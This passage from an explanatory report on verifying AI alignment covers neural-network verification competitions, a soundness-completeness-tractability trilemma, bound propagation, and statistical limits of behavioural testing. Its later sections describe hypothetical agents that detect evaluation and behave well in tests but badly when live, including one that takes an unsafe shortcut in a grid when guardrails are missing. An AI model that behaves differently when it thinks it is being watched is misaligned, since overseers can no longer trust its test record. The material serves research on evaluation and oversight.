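The organisers set networks of these sizes, but a tool may time out on any of them. The specifications are also modest, and a typical one requires that no small change to one particular image alter its classification. For the vision transformers, the change is at most 1/255 per pixel value. The team that proposed those transformers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times the size of VGG16 and more than a million times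 the size of these transformers.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year's competition, which again used the VGG16 and vision transformer problems. The new version of the competition's specification language is meant to express properties that apply one network more than once, which the old version couldn't do. A designer needs such properties to compare what a policy does in the test copy with what it does when live.

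The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Near the boundary of a specification, a proof about the exact network and a counterexample from running the rounded one can both look correct. Ladner and colleagues write that their new rules make such cases reproducible but can't remove them.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

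In March 2026, Agarwal combined the limits on computation and on testing into a trilemma. A verification procedure receives a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It is

- sound if it never certifies a misaligned system;
- complete if it certifies every aligned system;
- tractable if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

If P ≠ NP, no procedure can be sound, complete and polynomial-time for a rich class of systems, such as all ReLU networks. This trilemma holds because a sound and complete procedure always gives the right answer, so it solves an NP-hard problem.

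That already proves the trilemma, but Agarwal adds an argument meant to hold even if P = NP. A procedure can try only finitely many inputs in polynomial time. Some aligned system and some misaligned system agree on all of them, so the procedure gives both the same answer. A sound procedure must reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore incomplete.

This second argument works only for a procedure that has access only to outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the whole system. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. A procedure that can read θ can decide this immediately. A procedure with access only to outputs can test the single input 0.05 and get the right answer for every θ except 0.05 itself. So the trilemma still holds for procedures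 that can read the weights, but in that case it depends on P ≠ NP and concerns only the worst case.

Each practical method gives up one of the three properties.

| Method | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers, such as Marabou | Yes | Yes | No, exponential time in the worst case |
| Bound propagation | Yes | No, may fail to certify a safe network | Yes |
| Benchmarks, red-teaming and reward scores | No | Only relative to the score used | Yes |

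Bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, always outputs exactly 1. But each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the computed range for the sum is 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove that the output is at least 0.5. Treating x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5 separately narrows the computed range to 0.5 to 1.5 in each half, which is enough for the proof. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both years, combines bound propagation with this kind of splitting. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and when it does, the user has to give up either completeness or speed.

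Agarwal applied bound propagation, without splitting, to a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 on a square region of inputs. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region, but none covering 64% or more. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may violate the specification somewhere in the square. If it does, refusing to certify is correct, although Agarwal presents the result as a case of lost completeness.

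### What clean tests can show

Most evidence about language models comes from tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests alone can't identify which of several hypotheses about an agent is true, under three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- The agent's policy may depend on a signal correlated with being evaluated.
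- Two of the hypotheses imply the same behaviour on all the tested histories and different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of any tested history is the product of the evaluator's probabilities and the agent's. Both sets of probabilities are the same under the two hypotheses, so every possible test result is equally likely under both, and no rule for interpreting the results can identify the true hypothesis better than guessing would.

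Policies A and B are such a pair because they behave identically in the test copy. The proof relies almost entirely on the third assumption and doesn't need the second. But the second explains why more tests may not help. If the policy responds to a signal, an agent can pass on a given history during evaluation and fail on the same history when live. Tests can still find violations and put an upper bound on how often they occur under the tested conditions, so Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that testing is useless. Evidence about the agent's internals might also separate hypotheses that behavioural evidence can't.

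The limit on frequency follows from the calculation that gave three failures per million miles for the self-driving car. Suppose the evaluator draws n situations independently from the ones the agent will meet, and the agent breaks the rule in each with probability p. The chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can reject, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 0.05, which leaves

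p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3% per session. An agent with a rate at that bound has a 95% chance of breaking the rule at least once in the next 1,000 sessions, and the tests don't rule out such an agent.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator notices every violation and tests one agent, chosen in advance. Suppose a developer instead tries 100 versions, each with a violation rate of 0.3%, and releases one that passes 1,000 tests. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The released version's clean record is then no evidence that its violation rate is below 0.3%.

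The most important assumption is that the tests resemble deployment. If no situation is more than K times as likely in deployment as in the tests, the violation rate in deployment is at most K times the rate in the tests. With K = 10, the bound after 1,000 clean tests rises from 0.3% to 3%. If deployment includes situations that never occur in the tests, no finite K exists. Santos-Grueiro describes an imaginary agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails beside the safe path, but in deployment the guardrails are missing half the time. The agent takes a shortcut through the lava whenever they are missing. It passes every test, so the evaluator calculates a violation rate of at most 0.3%, but the true rate is 50%.

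An attacker can cause more harm than an unlucky shift in conditions, because they search for inputs on which the agent fails. Even if only one in a million of the full-length inputs counted earlier leads to an unapproved deletion, an attacker has 10^499,994 such inputs to find.
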